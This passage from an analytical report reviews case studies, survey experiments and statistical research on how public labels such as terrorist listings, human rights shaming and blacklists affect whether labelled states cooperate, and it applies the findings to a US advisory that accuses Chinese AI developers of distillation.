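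The Trump administration put Cuba back on the list in January 2021, days before leaving office. It cited, among other reasons, Cuba's refusal to extradite leaders of the ELN, a Colombian guerrilla group, who had come to Havana for peace talks. Cuba replied that the agreed rules for the talks forbade extradition. In January 2025 Joe Biden, also in his last days in office, announced he would remove Cuba again, and Donald Trump reversed the decision on 20 January. Cuba had just begun freeing 553 prisoners under an arrangement with the Vatican. It paused the releases after the reversal but completed them by March, so the relisting seems to have delayed that step without blocking it.

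A label that changes with the American president gives Cuba as little reason to change its conduct as a permanent one would. It may also deter other governments from hosting peace talks, if doing so can later count against them.

### Russia: evasion, and four responses at once

*Stigmatisation in International Relations* (Rogstad 2019), a study of Russia and the West from 1991 to 2016, adds stigma evasion as a fourth response. The idea comes from communication research on whether a labelled actor accepts that the label applies to it, and whether it accepts the public's view of what the label means. A state that evades stigma admits the act but denies that the act deserves the usual condemnation. It might claim that someone provoked it, that the matter is trivial, or that everyone does the same.

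Rogstad examined how Russia responded to criticism under four norms, and found that its response varied with the subject.

On capitalism, Russia mostly accepted the criticism. In 2009 President Dmitry Medvedev published an article calling the economy "primitive" and deploring centuries of corruption. His successor's government passed reforms to raise Russia's place in the World Bank's ranking of business conditions, and its place rose. Rogstad doubts that this acceptance was deep, and notes that Russia's leaders were profiting personally from access to world markets.

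Russia mainly rejected criticism of its democracy. After foreign observers criticised its 2003 parliamentary election, its ambassador to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe said their doubts were unfounded and accused Western governments of double standards. Officials later argued that Russia was a democracy that would develop at its own pace.

On human rights, Russia increasingly turned to counter-stigmatisation, presenting itself as the defender of "traditional values" against a decadent West, especially on gay rights. Yet Western governments had not criticised Russia much on gay rights before Moscow made the issue central to its campaign. Rogstad concludes that a state's reaction need not match how much stigma others have imposed. This suggests that a government can adopt the role of proud outcast for its own reasons, and that a researcher who looks only at the defiance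 could wrongly attribute it to a label.

The most direct labelling followed Russia's annexation of Crimea in March 2014. In response, Vladimir Putin denied any aggression and said the people of Crimea had freely decided their own future. Russian officials listed past American interventions, and state media spread alternative stories about the fighting in eastern Ukraine and about who had shot down the airliner MH17.

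Only some states accepted the label. Western countries imposed sanctions and suspended Russia from the G8. At the UN, 100 states voted for a resolution defending Ukraine's territorial integrity and 11 voted against, but 58 abstained and 24 were absent. The resolution did not mention Russia, which suggests its sponsors doubted that a direct accusation would pass as easily. Several states that abstained complained of double standards or Western meddling. Brazil, China, India and South Africa opposed excluding Russia from the G20 but did not endorse its position on Ukraine.

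Rogstad attributes this partial failure to Russia's size, the cost of sanctions to European businesses, and the West's own record, above all the invasion of Iraq. Cooperation became more selective but did not stop. Russia stayed in the negotiations that produced the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, and summits with Western leaders resumed within a couple of years.

This changed after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Morozov (2023) argues that the war turned Russia from a state that contested the rules from within the liberal order into an outcast that Western governments see as an existential enemy. The case cannot show how much the label contributed to that break, because Russia's conduct worsened sharply at the same time.

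### Disputes about the typology

The four responses are harder to tell apart than they appear from their definitions, so two researchers could classify the same speech differently. By Rogstad's definition, a state that evades stigma admits the act. Yet he also counts Russia's disinformation about Ukraine as evasion, although it was often meant to deny that Russian soldiers were involved. He and Adler-Nissen also define counter-stigmatisation differently. In her account the state accepts being different and takes pride in it, while in his it denies that the label applies.

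Some behaviour may not fit any of the categories. Kurowska and Reshetnikov (2021), in *Trickstery*, describe states that follow a norm so enthusiastically that they mock it. Such a state seems to endorse the norm while undermining it, so observers cannot easily tell whether it is conforming or defying. Putin's defence of the annexation of Crimea may be an example, since it cited Kosovo's independence as a precedent although Russia had always opposed that independence. Such conduct may harm cooperation more than open defiance does, because others can infer less from a government's signature if it signs agreements in this spirit.

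Scholars also disagree about where stigma comes from. In work that Rogstad summarises, the political scientist Ayşe Zarakol argues that non-Western leaders absorbed the idea that their countries were inferior, and that this belief did more than persuasion to hold the modern international order together. King Mongkut of Siam, for instance, claimed to have known that the earth was round long before his Western education, though he almost certainly learned it from that education. On Zarakol's view, governments may act to escape a stigma that nobody has recently voiced, and withdrawing a label would not remove it. Rogstad puts more weight on repeated interactions, in which the labelled state can push back.

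He also thinks Adler-Nissen is too quick to say that corruption rankings fall short of full stigma, because governments later use the judgements of campaign groups and international bodies to justify penalties.

Resistance to a label can also change the norm. Rogstad cites Jeffrey Chwieroth's research on Brazil and South Korea. International financial institutions heavily criticized both countries for restricting capital flows after the 2008 financial crisis. Brazil defended its controls openly, while South Korea denied that its measures broke the norm. Both countries' controls succeeded, and the stigma attached to such policies weakened. The defiance led to a revised rule that more countries could accept.

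### What cooperation remains possible

| Response | Main example | Cooperation that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | West Germany | Nearly full, though with long-lasting limits on military action |
| Rejection | Austria | Selective: work under the EU treaties continued while bilateral contacts froze |
| Counter-stigmatisation | Cuba | Through rival institutions, with covert talks with the labeller |
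| Evasion, mixed with rejection and counter-stigmatisation | Russia, 2014–16 | Selective: talks on other subjects continued, and non-Western partners stayed neutral |

How a state responds to a label matters most when cooperation requires it to admit facts. A state that rejects or evades a label has to keep disputing what happened, as Russia did over MH17, and this makes a joint investigation very difficult. Reporting an AI accident also means admitting facts, so a government that has spent months denying that its developers are reckless would find it awkward to report that one of their systems had caused harm. It could still discuss testing methods.

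China is more like Russia than like postwar Germany, because it is powerful, has partners outside the West and does not depend on American approval. If Adler-Nissen is right about what shapes a state's response, China is unlikely to accept American labels as deserved. But Russia's responses have varied, which suggests that a rival may accept criticism on a subject where it wants the same thing as its critics.

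### How much the cases prove

Adler-Nissen chose her three countries because their responses roughly matched her three types. The cases illustrate the types well, but they can't show how common each response is or how many labelled states fit none of the types. Rogstad (2022) points out in *When Stigmatization Fails* that research in this field has also concentrated on labels that worked.

Her explanation also has an evidence problem. She relies on public sources such as speeches, laws and newspapers, and says she is not trying to establish anyone's motives. Yet she expects a state's response to depend on whether it shares the norm, which is a claim about what its leaders and citizens believe. If the main sign that Germany shared the norm is that it accepted the stigma, the explanation is circular. Evidence of those beliefs that predates the label, such as earlier laws or opinion polls, would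 test the explanation better.

None of the cases includes a similar state that escaped the label. Italy could serve as a comparison for Austria, because its 1994 government included the National Alliance, a party that grew out of the postwar neo-fascist movement, yet the other EU members did not freeze relations with it. Comparing how the two governments behaved in EU negotiations would reveal more about the label's effect than the Austrian case alone. Each label also came with material penalties, from military occupation to trade sanctions. Adler-Nissen and Rogstad both count such penalties as part of stigmatisation, so their studies were not designed to separate the effect of the words from that of the penalties.

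Defenders of this research reply that a label has no fixed effect to measure, because its effect depends on how the target and the audience understand it. Adler-Nissen says she is studying how the two sides negotiate the label's meaning. In the Austrian case, someone compiling a dataset from official documents would find a report declaring the measures effective and might record a success, although the declaration was largely a way for the 14 governments to save face. The UN vote on Ukraine was likewise a less clear condemnation of Russia than it appears, as states' explanations of their votes show.

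Case studies can also refute general claims. The secret talks between the United States and Cuba show that a label does not always block negotiation. But studying Russia's statements after 2014, however closely, cannot show what it would have agreed to if Western governments had imposed the same sanctions without calling it an aggressor.

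## Survey experiments on labels and public support for cooperation

Researchers can't observe what would have happened in 2014 without the accusations against Russia, but they can describe the same events to different people in different words. They assign the versions at random, so a difference between the groups' answers that is too large to be chance must come from the wording. Link's 1987 experiment on former mental patients used this method, and political scientists have since applied it to states.

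Even when a survey experiment randomly assigns labels and describes the same conduct to everyone, the label can change what respondents think the target did. Someone who reads that a government is a cult may assume that it has broken promises the text never mentions. That assumption is part of the label's effect, since a label can affect answers by making people expect the target to cheat. But it is hard to tell from one experiment why the label changed people's answers.

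### A senator who changes his mind about Iran

In *The cost of dehumanization*, Ghosn and Bayram (2025) tested whether demonising an enemy makes it harder for politicians to win support for working with that enemy later. The polling firm YouGov recruited 1,000 Americans in October and November 2018, and 908 of them made up the four groups compared. All of them first read real figures about attacks by the terrorist group Islamic State (ISIS), then an invented news item. In the news item, the top US military officer and the CIA director called for cooperation with Iran in Syria, which they considered necessary to defeat ISIS. Respondents also read that members of Congress from both parties had objected to working with Iran.

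Respondents then read about John Ramsey, a fictional senator who had opposed working with Iran but changed his mind after a briefing from security officials. In one version, Ramsey had said that the United States should not cooperate with Iran under any circumstances. In the other, he had said that Iran "is run by a messianic apocalyptic cult" determined to destroy the Middle East, and that any agreement with it was like an agreement with the devil. The researchers also varied whether he was a Republican or a Democrat. Finally, respondents rated their own support for cooperating with Iran against ISIS from 1 (strong opposition) to 4 (strong support).

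When the senator was a Republican, average support was 2.85 if he had only opposed cooperation and 2.45 if he had used the harsher language. The harsher language lowered the predicted chance that a respondent strongly supported cooperation from 20 percent to 9 percent, and raised the chance of strong opposition from 7 percent to 16 percent. When the senator was a Democrat, the same words reduced strong support by only about 4 percentage points.

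About 64 percent of all respondents still supported cooperation, strongly or otherwise, but support varied widely between the groups. The model's coefficients imply that the language lowered total support from about 73 percent to 52 percent with a Republican senator, and from about 69 percent to 62 percent with a Democrat. A majority still supported cooperation in both cases, though only barely with the Republican. Respondents had also just read that two senior security officials considered cooperation necessary, so a real leader with divided advisers might start from much lower support.

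Ghosn and Bayram think the Republican's words did more damage because Americans see Republicans as tougher on security, so a Republican's description of an enemy causes more fear and mistrust. If they are right, the larger effect is more relevant to the distillation advisory, which came out under a Republican president. But the advisory's language is much less emotional than a senator's talk of the devil, and few voters will have read it.

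The two versions of the senator's past differ in more than how they describe Iran. The harsher one also condemns agreements with Iran, which is very close to what the survey then asks about, and it attributes to Iran the aim of destroying the region, which the milder version does not mention. Ghosn and Bayram anticipate part of this objection and reply that such language is meant to make Iran look like an unreliable partner. That is a fair defence of the experiment as a test of demonising rhetoric as politicians use it, but the experiment does not show how much effect a label alone would have. A word like "malicious", with nothing said about agreements, would probably have less.

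Other features of the design may make the effect look too small. The milder version was already hostile, so the experiment measures only what the demonising language added to plain opposition. Americans had also heard such language about Iran for decades, so one more sentence could only remind them of it.

The researchers give three reasons why the effects of such language might last after the politician changes their mind. People notice information that fits their image of an enemy and overlook the rest. They attribute an enemy's bad acts to its nature and its good acts to circumstances. And if they see their own side as the opposite of an evil enemy, cooperating with that enemy feels immoral. Ghosn and Bayram cite a 1990 experiment in which Stillinger and colleagues found that Americans were more likely to support a disarmament plan when they thought it came from President Reagan than from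 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev.

The Iran experiment cannot show which of these reasons is at work. The difference matters because inspections could win back some voters if a label mainly makes them expect cheating, but would not win back those who think that dealing with the target is wrong even if it keeps its word.

The experiment also did not measure an audience cost directly. Respondents rated cooperation with Iran but did not rate Senator Ramsey, so they may have disliked his new policy without intending to punish him for it.

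The effect shrank but did not disappear when the researchers adjusted for respondents' feelings about Iran and their general views on foreign policy. With a Republican senator, the adjusted chance of strong opposition rose from 5 percent to 10 percent. This adjustment may overcorrect, because respondents answered the questions about these attitudes after reading about the senator, and his language could already have changed how they felt about Iran.

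### Calling an act terrorism

Experiments on the word "terrorist" come closer to changing the label alone. In *What Does the "Terrorist" Label Really Do?*, Baele and colleagues (2019) gave each of 481 participants one of three press articles about a street shooting. The articles described the shooting identically but called the gunman a "terrorist", an "Islamist" or a "shooter". Baele and colleagues report that "terrorist" and "Islamist" both had very strong effects on how participants saw the security situation and which policies they preferred.

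Other researchers have found much weaker effects. In *Is terrorism necessarily violent?*, Ben Sasson-Gordis and Yakter (2023) cite a 2021 study by Feick and colleagues, which found that labels had little effect on how threatened people felt compared with emotional descriptions of the violence. Ben Sasson-Gordis and Yakter suggest that the evidence is mixed because most people already think of violent attacks as terrorism, so the word adds little. The label might have more effect when an act is not obviously terrorism.

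To test this, they surveyed 2,005 Israeli Jews in May 2022. Each respondent read that Israeli leaders had condemned one of four Palestinian actions: attempts to kill and injure Israelis, efforts to promote an economic boycott, petitions to the international court in The Hague, or illegal building in the West Bank. In half the versions, the leaders called the action a form of terror, such as "economic terror". Respondents then rated, from 1 to 10, how much they agreed that the action was terrorism and that Israel was justified in using force to stop it.

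For the three nonviolent actions, the label raised average agreement that the action was terrorism from 6.4 to 6.8. It also seemed to raise support for force, but that result fell just short of statistical significance. Agreement that an action was terrorism was about 1.8 points higher for violent actions than for nonviolent ones, a difference more than four times the effect of the label. The experiment varied conduct and label separately, so their effects can be compared directly, which is never possible in the historical cases. The comparison somewhat overstates the relative importance of conduct, because the label changed by only one word while the conduct ranged from filing a petition to killing people.

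The label had a larger effect on centrists. Among them, agreement that a nonviolent action was terrorism rose from 6.1 to 6.9, and support for using force rose from 6.3 to 7.2. The estimated share of centrists who strongly supported force rose from 38 to 53 percent. The researchers had predicted that the label would mainly affect either the right or the left, so this result deserves some caution. But when they repeated the experiment with 1,135 American volunteers and Iranian actions, the label again had its strongest effect in the middle, among political independents.

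A label that moves only centrists could still matter, because a government usually needs their support to win a majority for a controversial agreement. Distillation may also be more like a boycott than a shooting, in that few voters are likely to have a settled view of how serious it is, so a word like "malicious" could influence them more. However, the experiment did not ask about cooperation, and someone who wants to stop an action by force may still favour talks with the people responsible.

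### The accuser's credibility

People in countries outside a quarrel may judge an accusation largely by who makes it. Chaudoin and Lim (2025), in *Persuasion and Backlash from International Law in Global Swing States*, describe this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence. Suppose a person initially puts the probability that the target is guilty at *g*, and thinks the accuser's statements are correct with probability *s*. After hearing the accusation, the person should put the probability of guilt at

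*g* × *s* / (*g* × *s* + (1 − *g*) × (1 − *s*))

For example, suppose someone initially puts the probability of guilt at 0.4. If this person thinks the accuser is right 80 percent of the time, the accusation raises that probability to 0.73. If they think the accuser is right 50 percent of the time, it stays at 0.4. If they think the accuser is right only 30 percent of the time, it falls to 0.22, because an accusation from someone who is usually wrong suggests innocence.

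Chaudoin and Lim tested the model in October 2024 on 6,742 people in India, Indonesia, South Africa and Turkey, countries that do not consistently side with the West or its rivals. One group read only that Russia had invaded Ukraine in 2022. The other groups also read that the United States or the International Criminal Court (ICC), depending on the group, had accused Russian leaders of war crimes.

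On average, the American accusation made people slightly less likely to believe that Russian leaders had committed war crimes, and less supportive of sanctions. The court's accusation barely changed average belief in Russian guilt, but that average combined opposite reactions. Belief rose from about 62 to 65 on a 100-point scale among people who trusted the court and had doubted Russia's guilt, and fell from about 77 to 74 among people who distrusted the court and had thought Russia guilty. Either change alone could be due to chance, but the difference between them is unlikely to be. The American accusation lowered belief by 3 to 4 points among people who distrusted the United States and had almost no effect among those who trusted it.

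The accusations also affected trust in the accusers. Trust in the United States fell by about 1.5 points out of 100 when it made the accusation, while trust in the court rose by about 1.8 points when it made the same one. The model had not predicted these opposite effects. Chaudoin and Lim suggest that people may assume a court, unlike a government, has weighed evidence under a fixed procedure.

These effects are small, and the accusation concerned specific crimes rather than Russia's character. Many respondents had probably heard it before. Still, the results give reason to doubt that American labels will do much to turn the public in countries like these against Chinese AI developers. They also fit the modelling result that punishing violators works better when an institution everyone trusts gives the verdict. People in Jakarta or Pretoria would be more likely to believe a report that a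 developer had hidden an accident if it came from an independent inspectorate than if it came from the US government.

### What an accuser gains

Kohama, Inamasu and Tago (2017), in *To Denounce, or Not To Denounce*, found a reason for governments to keep making accusations even if those accusations persuade so few people. In November 2014 they told 2,059 people in Japan about a near miss between fighter jets from two unnamed countries. Each country then either declined to comment, defended its own flight as routine and legitimate, or denounced the other's action as "extremely dangerous and abnormal". Respondents rated their support for each country from 1 to 4.

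When the other country stayed silent, a country scored an average of 1.56 if it also stayed silent, 2.57 if it defended itself, and 3.05 if it denounced the other. The shares of respondents who supported it were 12, 62 and 76 percent, respectively. When the other country denounced, denouncing it in return still scored highest, but the gain over staying silent was much smaller, with averages of about 2.1 and 1.47.

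Kohama and colleagues liken this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting although both would gain from mutual restraint. The comparison is loose, because two countries that denounced each other were more popular than two that both stayed silent. Since restraint never increased popularity, any harm from mutual denunciation must come from something the survey did not measure, such as the two governments later failing to reach an agreement.

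The averages leave out people who answered "don't know", about 40 percent of respondents when both countries gave the same kind of statement. The message also condemned an act, so it was not a label. But the main result held up the following June in the United States and South Korea, where about 2,000 people in each country read the same scenario with China and Japan named. In both samples, China and Japan each became more popular when they denounced a silent opponent.

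In the Japanese experiment, people suspected a silent government of hiding something, especially if the other side had denounced it. This is a problem for an AI incident channel, which governments would use for private exchanges, often while saying little in public. After an AI accident that crossed a border, both governments would therefore have a reason to accuse each other before their engineers had worked out what happened. They might reduce that temptation by agreeing in advance on a short joint statement, so that neither has to choose between silence and accusation.

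### How the accused answers

Accused governments rarely stay silent, and *Smoke and Mirrors* (Morse and Pratt, 2025) tested which of their replies work. In September 2024, about 2,800 Americans read about an unnamed country accused either of invading a neighbour or of imprisoning its political opponents. The government either declined to comment, denied the act, admitted it but dismissed the rule against it as out of date, or admitted it but claimed that special circumstances excused it. In the invasion story, the excuse was self-defence against countries that harbour terrorists.

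These replies roughly match the responses that Adler-Nissen and Rogstad found in their case studies. A state rejects stigma by issuing a denial and evades it by offering an excuse. Attacking the rule is closest to counter-stigmatisation.

Denial reduced people's willingness to punish the country by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary. Excuses reduced it by more, and attacks on the rule had no clear effect. Denial made people less certain that the government had done what it was accused of, while excuses made them less outraged. When a United Nations expert body contradicted the government, denial no longer helped, but excuses still did. A labelled state therefore has more to gain from denying or excusing a violation than from attacking the rule, at least with the American public.

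Morse and Pratt also varied whether the country had a history of following or violating international law. The excuse changed willingness to punish about one and a half times as much as this history did. A bad record therefore made respondents more willing to punish a government accused of the same act, but a good excuse could more than offset this.

They then repeated the survey with 285 officials, most of them American, from the foreign and defence ministries of nine countries. The officials responded much as the public had. Excuses seemed to work on officials from richer Western countries and denials on those from countries such as India and Nigeria, but the sample was too small to be confident of that difference. Only about 2 percent of the officials the researchers contacted took part, so those who did may not be typical.

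Another common reply is whataboutism, answering an accusation by pointing to the accuser's own offences, as Russian officials did after the annexation of Crimea. In terms of Chaudoin and Lim's model, this reply attacks the accuser's credibility without disputing the facts. It should work best on people undecided about the accuser, since those who already distrust the accuser don't need persuading.

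Evidence on whether counter-accusations work is mixed. In the fighter-jet experiment, an accused country did better by denouncing its accuser than by defending itself. But Chaudoin and Lim cite work by Mattingly and Sundquist on Chinese diplomats' messages to people in India, where positive messages about China were persuasive and attacks on the United States backfired. The fighter-jet survey did not name the countries, but this probably does not explain the difference in results. About half of the Japanese respondents recognised that the story was based on China and Japan, and their answers differed little from everyone else's.

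Citizens of the accused country may react differently from outsiders, because the accusation is partly about them. Chaudoin and Lim describe a survey in Turkey by Cope and Crabtree, who found that reminding people of their country's legal duties towards refugees backfired, especially among supporters of the governing party. Chaudoin and Lim also cite Brutger and Strezhnev, who found that news of an international dispute involving people's own country could worsen their opinion of the institution handling it.

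Neither finding concerns China or a label as harsh as "malicious", and a legal reminder is much milder than an accusation. If Chinese citizens reacted the same way, an American label would make cooperation easier for Beijing to refuse and more embarrassing to accept. Leaders of both the labelling and the labelled state would then face audience costs, although leaders who control the press can limit how much their citizens hear.

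### From survey answers to an AI agreement

Members of the public do not negotiate AI agreements. Ghosn and Bayram expect demonising language to influence leaders less than voters, because leaders see classified information and can weigh their options better. But they do not think leaders are immune, and they quote an account in which President George H. W. Bush was slow to change his view of Gorbachev and did so only after the Berlin Wall fell. Morse and Pratt's officials are the only policymakers in the samples described here, and they were asked about punishing a country, not bargaining with one.

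How much voters' opinions matter probably depends on how visible the agreement is. Joint operations with Iran would be front-page news, as would a treaty that let Chinese inspectors into American data centres. An arrangement for engineers to warn each other about runaway software might attract little attention unless a politician attacked it. Public hostility is therefore more likely to rule out the most visible forms of cooperation than to stop all of it.

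Respondents also answered soon after reading a single short text, so the experiments cannot show whether the effects would last a week. Outside a survey, people hear a label many times, along with arguments against it. Repetition could strengthen the effect, but Kohama and colleagues expect it to weaken the effect of denunciations, because each new one would be less credible.

Some of the fieldwork is also old. The Japanese survey dates from 2014 and the Iran experiment from 2018. Even the 2024 survey of the four non-aligned countries came before a further fall in the United States' standing abroad. Chaudoin and Lim cite 2025 polling from more than 100 countries in which China's net favourability was 19 points higher than America's. If trust in the accuser matters as much as Chaudoin and Lim find, American accusations may backfire more now than when these surveys were done.

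None of these experiments dealt with AI. A direct test could use the September advisory. One group would read nothing about distillation, a second would read that six Chinese firms had broken American companies' terms of use, and a third would read the same statement with the firms described as malicious actors. All respondents would then say whether they supported an incident channel, shared testing methods and mutual inspections. Comparing the second and third groups would show how much the label changed support beyond the effect of the finding alone. The researchers would also need to run a version in China and ask the same people again some weeks later.

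## Statistical studies of shaming, listing and formal labels

Researchers can compare many real cases to see how governments act after a public accusation, which survey answers cannot show. But the accusations were not assigned at random, so the effects of the label are again mixed with the effects of the conduct. Few of the datasets record labels in the strict sense, because human rights groups mostly condemn particular abuses.

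### What governments do after public criticism

Hafner-Burton's *Sticks and Stones* (2008) was the first worldwide statistical test of whether governments treat their citizens better after public criticism. She used data on 145 countries from 1975 to 2000 and counted how many of three sources criticised each country each year: Amnesty International, the news magazines *Newsweek* and *The Economist*, and the UN Commission on Human Rights. She then looked at abuses in the following year, adjusting for each country's earlier abuses, political system, treaty commitments, wealth, population and wars.

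Her scale of political terror ran from 0 to 8 and covered killing, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment. With each additional source of criticism, the next year's score was 0.055 points higher, which could easily be due to chance. The score for torture alone was 0.047 points higher on a scale from 0 to 2, and the score for disappearances was 0.029 points higher. Neither of these increases is likely to be due to chance. Violations of political rights, such as abuses of the electoral process, were slightly lower after criticism, but this could also be due to chance.

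Hafner-Burton concludes that governments often improve political rights after criticism but rarely reduce terror and sometimes increase it. Her main estimates support the weaker claim that criticism did not noticeably reduce terror and that any increase was small.

She suggests that leaders can change election laws more easily than they can control police officers and prison guards. Some leaders also use violence to cancel out the reforms they make under pressure. Robert Mugabe, who closely followed foreign press coverage of himself, held elections in Zimbabwe but cracked down on his rivals around almost every one. An AI developer under criticism could similarly publish a new safety policy within weeks while changing little about how it trains its models.

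The main threat to these estimates is that campaigners may speak out because they see a crackdown coming, in which case criticism would precede worse abuse without causing it. Publicity may also lead the US State Department, whose annual reports supplied the terror scores, to notice abuses it would otherwise have missed. Hafner-Burton tried to solve the first problem by using facts about a country that should affect how much criticism it receives but not how it treats its citizens, such as the size of its armed forces and how often it missed votes in the UN General Assembly. These facts predicted criticism too weakly to give a reliable answer about terror, and the size of the armed forces may also affect repression directly, by making it easier. For political rights, she could add data on foreign aid, and each extra source of criticism was associated with a fall of 0.123 points on a scale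 from 0 to 6, a result on the border of statistical significance.

Critics did not always choose the worst offenders, which helps researchers separate the effects of criticism from the effects of conduct. Eleven countries had the worst possible terror score in 2000, but only three of them (China, Russia and Sierra Leone) were among Amnesty's ten main targets that year. The United Kingdom and the United States were also among the ten.

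Adler-Nissen's argument implies that states that share a norm should respond better to criticism. Hafner-Burton found that, when criticized, neither democracies nor countries that had ratified the relevant human rights treaties improved more than other states, although ratification is weak evidence of what a government believes.

The clearest contrary result comes from Latin America. Franklin (2008), in *Shame on You*, analysed 873 protests and other challenges to governments in seven countries between 1981 and 1995, and found that governments repressed later challenges less after criticism of their human rights record. Hafner-Burton's estimate for the Americas, covering 1984 to 2000, shows more terror after criticism but fewer violations of political rights. Both results may be right, because soldiers facing a demonstration act in front of witnesses, and a government that fears more bad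 publicity may restrain them without treating its prisoners any better.

Other studies, including DeMeritt (2012) on government killing, have found improvements. Murdie and Davis (2012) found that criticism from human rights organisations helped only where such organisations also worked inside the country or other outsiders added to the pressure.

### Criticism from friends and from rivals

Some of this disagreement may arise because the studies treat all critics alike. In *The relational politics of shame*, Terman and Voeten (2017) examined 41,066 recommendations from the UN's Universal Periodic Review, which began in 2008. Member states take turns receiving recommendations on their human rights records from other governments, and they publicly accept or decline each one. States accepted 96 percent of recommendations when the other government praised them or asked for very little, but 56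 percent when it demanded a change in behaviour.

Terman and Voeten measured how close two governments were by how similarly they voted in the General Assembly. A state was about 6 percentage points more likely to accept a recommendation if the critic was one standard deviation closer to it. This difference rose to 8 points for recommendations that demanded a change in behaviour. A state was also about 5 points more likely to accept a recommendation from a country that supplied it with weapons. Military alliances and foreign aid had less consistent effects. The analysis controls for how readily each state accepts recommendations and how often each critic's recommendations are accepted, so in effect it compares the same government's answers to friendly and unfriendly critics on the same broad subject.

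Friends were gentler on average, but military allies still made 1,454 of the most demanding recommendations. Terman and Voeten argue that a friend's criticism is persuasive because the friend risks a valuable relationship by making it. A rival risks much less, so the target can dismiss the criticism as an attempt to damage its reputation. A government that accepts a rival's demand may also look as if it is giving in to an enemy, a form of audience cost.

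Differences in what friends and rivals recommend could explain part of the result. Terman has since found that rivals tend to shame each other on sensitive issues that threaten a government's status and legitimacy. The 2017 analysis sorted recommendations into only eight subjects, so a friend and a rival could make very different demands on the same subject. Governments also invite friendly states to speak at their reviews, and may already know what those states will recommend.

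Governments also don't always act on the recommendations they accept. In a count cited by Terman and Voeten, governments had, after two and a half years, at least partly carried out 48 percent of the recommendations they accepted and 19 percent of the others. But governments probably accept recommendations they already plan to carry out, so acceptance may have caused little of that gap.

In *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023), Terman uses cross-national data, survey experiments and case studies to argue that shaming by a rival often makes the target behave worse. Leaders can win support at home by defying a foreign critic, and she gives Russia as an example in CISAC's *State shaming often ineffective*. In an essay for Public Seminar, she describes how the US senator Ted Cruz proposed in 2014 to rename the street outside the Chinese embassy in Washington after the dissident Liu Xiaobo. Some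 people in China then urged their government to rename the American embassy's address "Snowden Street", after the man who leaked secrets about US surveillance, but neither proposal gave the other government a reason to change anything.

Condemning a rival is also politically easy, while condemning a friend puts a valuable relationship at risk. Governments therefore shame others most often where it is least likely to help, as Terman explains in the University of Chicago's *When does shaming work*. Some governments may not mind if shaming doesn't help. A 2024 review of *The Geopolitics of Shaming* describes her idea of "weaponized shaming", which a government uses to damage the target's reputation. A government with that aim loses nothing if the target becomes defiant, unless it later needs the target's help.

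The political scientist Jack Snyder attributes defiance to group emotions. People who identify with their country or religion can easily take an outsider's condemnation as contempt for all of them, and local leaders can use their anger to build lasting resistance to the norm itself. Snyder (2019) also reviews the statistical evidence on human rights shaming and calls it mixed, with causes and conditions that are hard to sort out. This evidence gives the backlash theory only limited support. The UN data cannot test the theory because they only compare critics with each other, without a comparison to cases where no one criticised.

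When the US accuses Chinese AI developers, it is the kind of critic whose recommendations governments are least inclined to accept. Beijing might take the same complaint more seriously from a government it considers a partner, if one were willing to make it.

### Terrorist lists and negotiations

Governments that place an armed group on a terrorist list are labelling it in the full sense. *Introducing the Proscription of Armed Actors Dataset* (Lundgren, Janson and Lundqvist, 2024) covers the lists of 18 governments and international bodies from 1979 to 2022. It records 884 listings of 386 groups, and 89 percent of the listings date from 2001 or later. The United States made 269 of them and China only 2. Most listings also impose penalties. More than 80 percent include an asset freeze, and similar shares ban financing or other support.

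Phillips, a political scientist who studies terrorist designation, notes that listing a group can legally prohibit mediators from working with it and can make negotiations politically harder for a government to justify to its citizens. A government could remove the legal obstacle, which comes from the sanction, by exempting mediators, but the political obstacle would remain because it comes from the label. An accusation such as the September 2026 advisory on distillation creates the political obstacle without banning contact.

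It is harder to establish whether listing makes talks rarer or wars longer. The claim that listing complicates mediation comes mainly from interviews and case studies, and Lundgren and colleagues published their dataset partly so that others could test this claim on more conflicts.

Simply comparing listed and unlisted groups can be misleading, because governments are more likely to list violent groups, and violence may itself affect whether a group negotiates. *Rewarding Bad Behavior* (Thomas, 2014), which studied attacks rather than listing, found that in civil wars, groups that carried out more terror attacks were more likely to take part in negotiations and won more concessions. Thomas argues that such attacks undermine a state's ability to win, which pushes it towards conciliation.

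Suppose, for illustration, that without any listing, 50 percent of violent groups and 30 percent of less violent groups would enter talks, and that listing a group lowers its chance of doing so by 10 percentage points. If governments list all the violent groups and no others, 40 percent of listed groups will enter talks, compared with 30 percent of unlisted ones. Listing would then appear to encourage negotiation even though it discourages it. The bias usually runs the other way, with bad conduct making a label look more harmful than it is.

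Lee and Tominaga (2023), in *The Determinants of Terrorist Listing*, argue that governments list groups partly because of the threat the groups pose and partly because of alliances and rivalries between states. Researchers estimating how listing affects the chance of a settlement therefore have to control for a group's foreign supporters and opponents, who may also affect that chance, as well as for its violence.

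Most of the statistical work measures violence rather than negotiation. *Hard Choices, Soft Targets* covers 534 terrorist groups, 66 of which the United States eventually put on its main list of foreign terrorist organisations. Listing seemed to restrain groups that were young, secular and without institutional support, but it could backfire against groups that were well established, religious or sponsored by a state. Political Violence at a Glance's *Why the “Terrorist” Label Helps Some Groups and Hurts Others* adds that listing had no average effect on the violence of young religious groups, but was associated with more attacks as those groups aged. The 66 groups were already more violent and better connected than the rest before the United States listed them, so some of the apparent backfiring may reflect groups that were already growing stronger.

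In a first test on the intensity of civil wars, Lundgren and colleagues found that the fighting parties' behaviour depended on who issued the listing and what it involved. A study that treats all listings alike could therefore average opposing effects together.

### A blacklist that countries can leave

Removals from terrorist lists are rare. Lundgren and colleagues counted 55, or one for every 16 listings. By contrast, the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, had removed every entry from its first blacklist by October 2006. It had named 15 countries and territories as non-cooperative in June 2000, judging them by published criteria, and later added eight more. It removed each one after the government had passed the missing laws and begun to apply them.

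Russia, a powerful state that resented Western criticism on other subjects, was on the first list. It changed its laws while publicly listed, came off the list in 2002, and in 2003 joined the Task Force, which had listed it. It probably helped that the demands were detailed, because Russian officials could see what they had to do and could present the new laws as useful to Russian banks.

The record of 23 listings and 23 removals has no comparison group, and some of those governments might have passed the laws anyway. In a 2019 statistical study of the Task Force's later lists, the political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries were more likely to criminalize terrorist financing. She attributes much of the pressure to banks and investors, who treat a listed country as a greater risk. If she is right, the label worked largely because of the material losses that followed, even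 though the Task Force cannot fine anyone. Countries may also pass laws to get off a list and then enforce them weakly, much as the governments Hafner-Burton studied improved political rights on paper.

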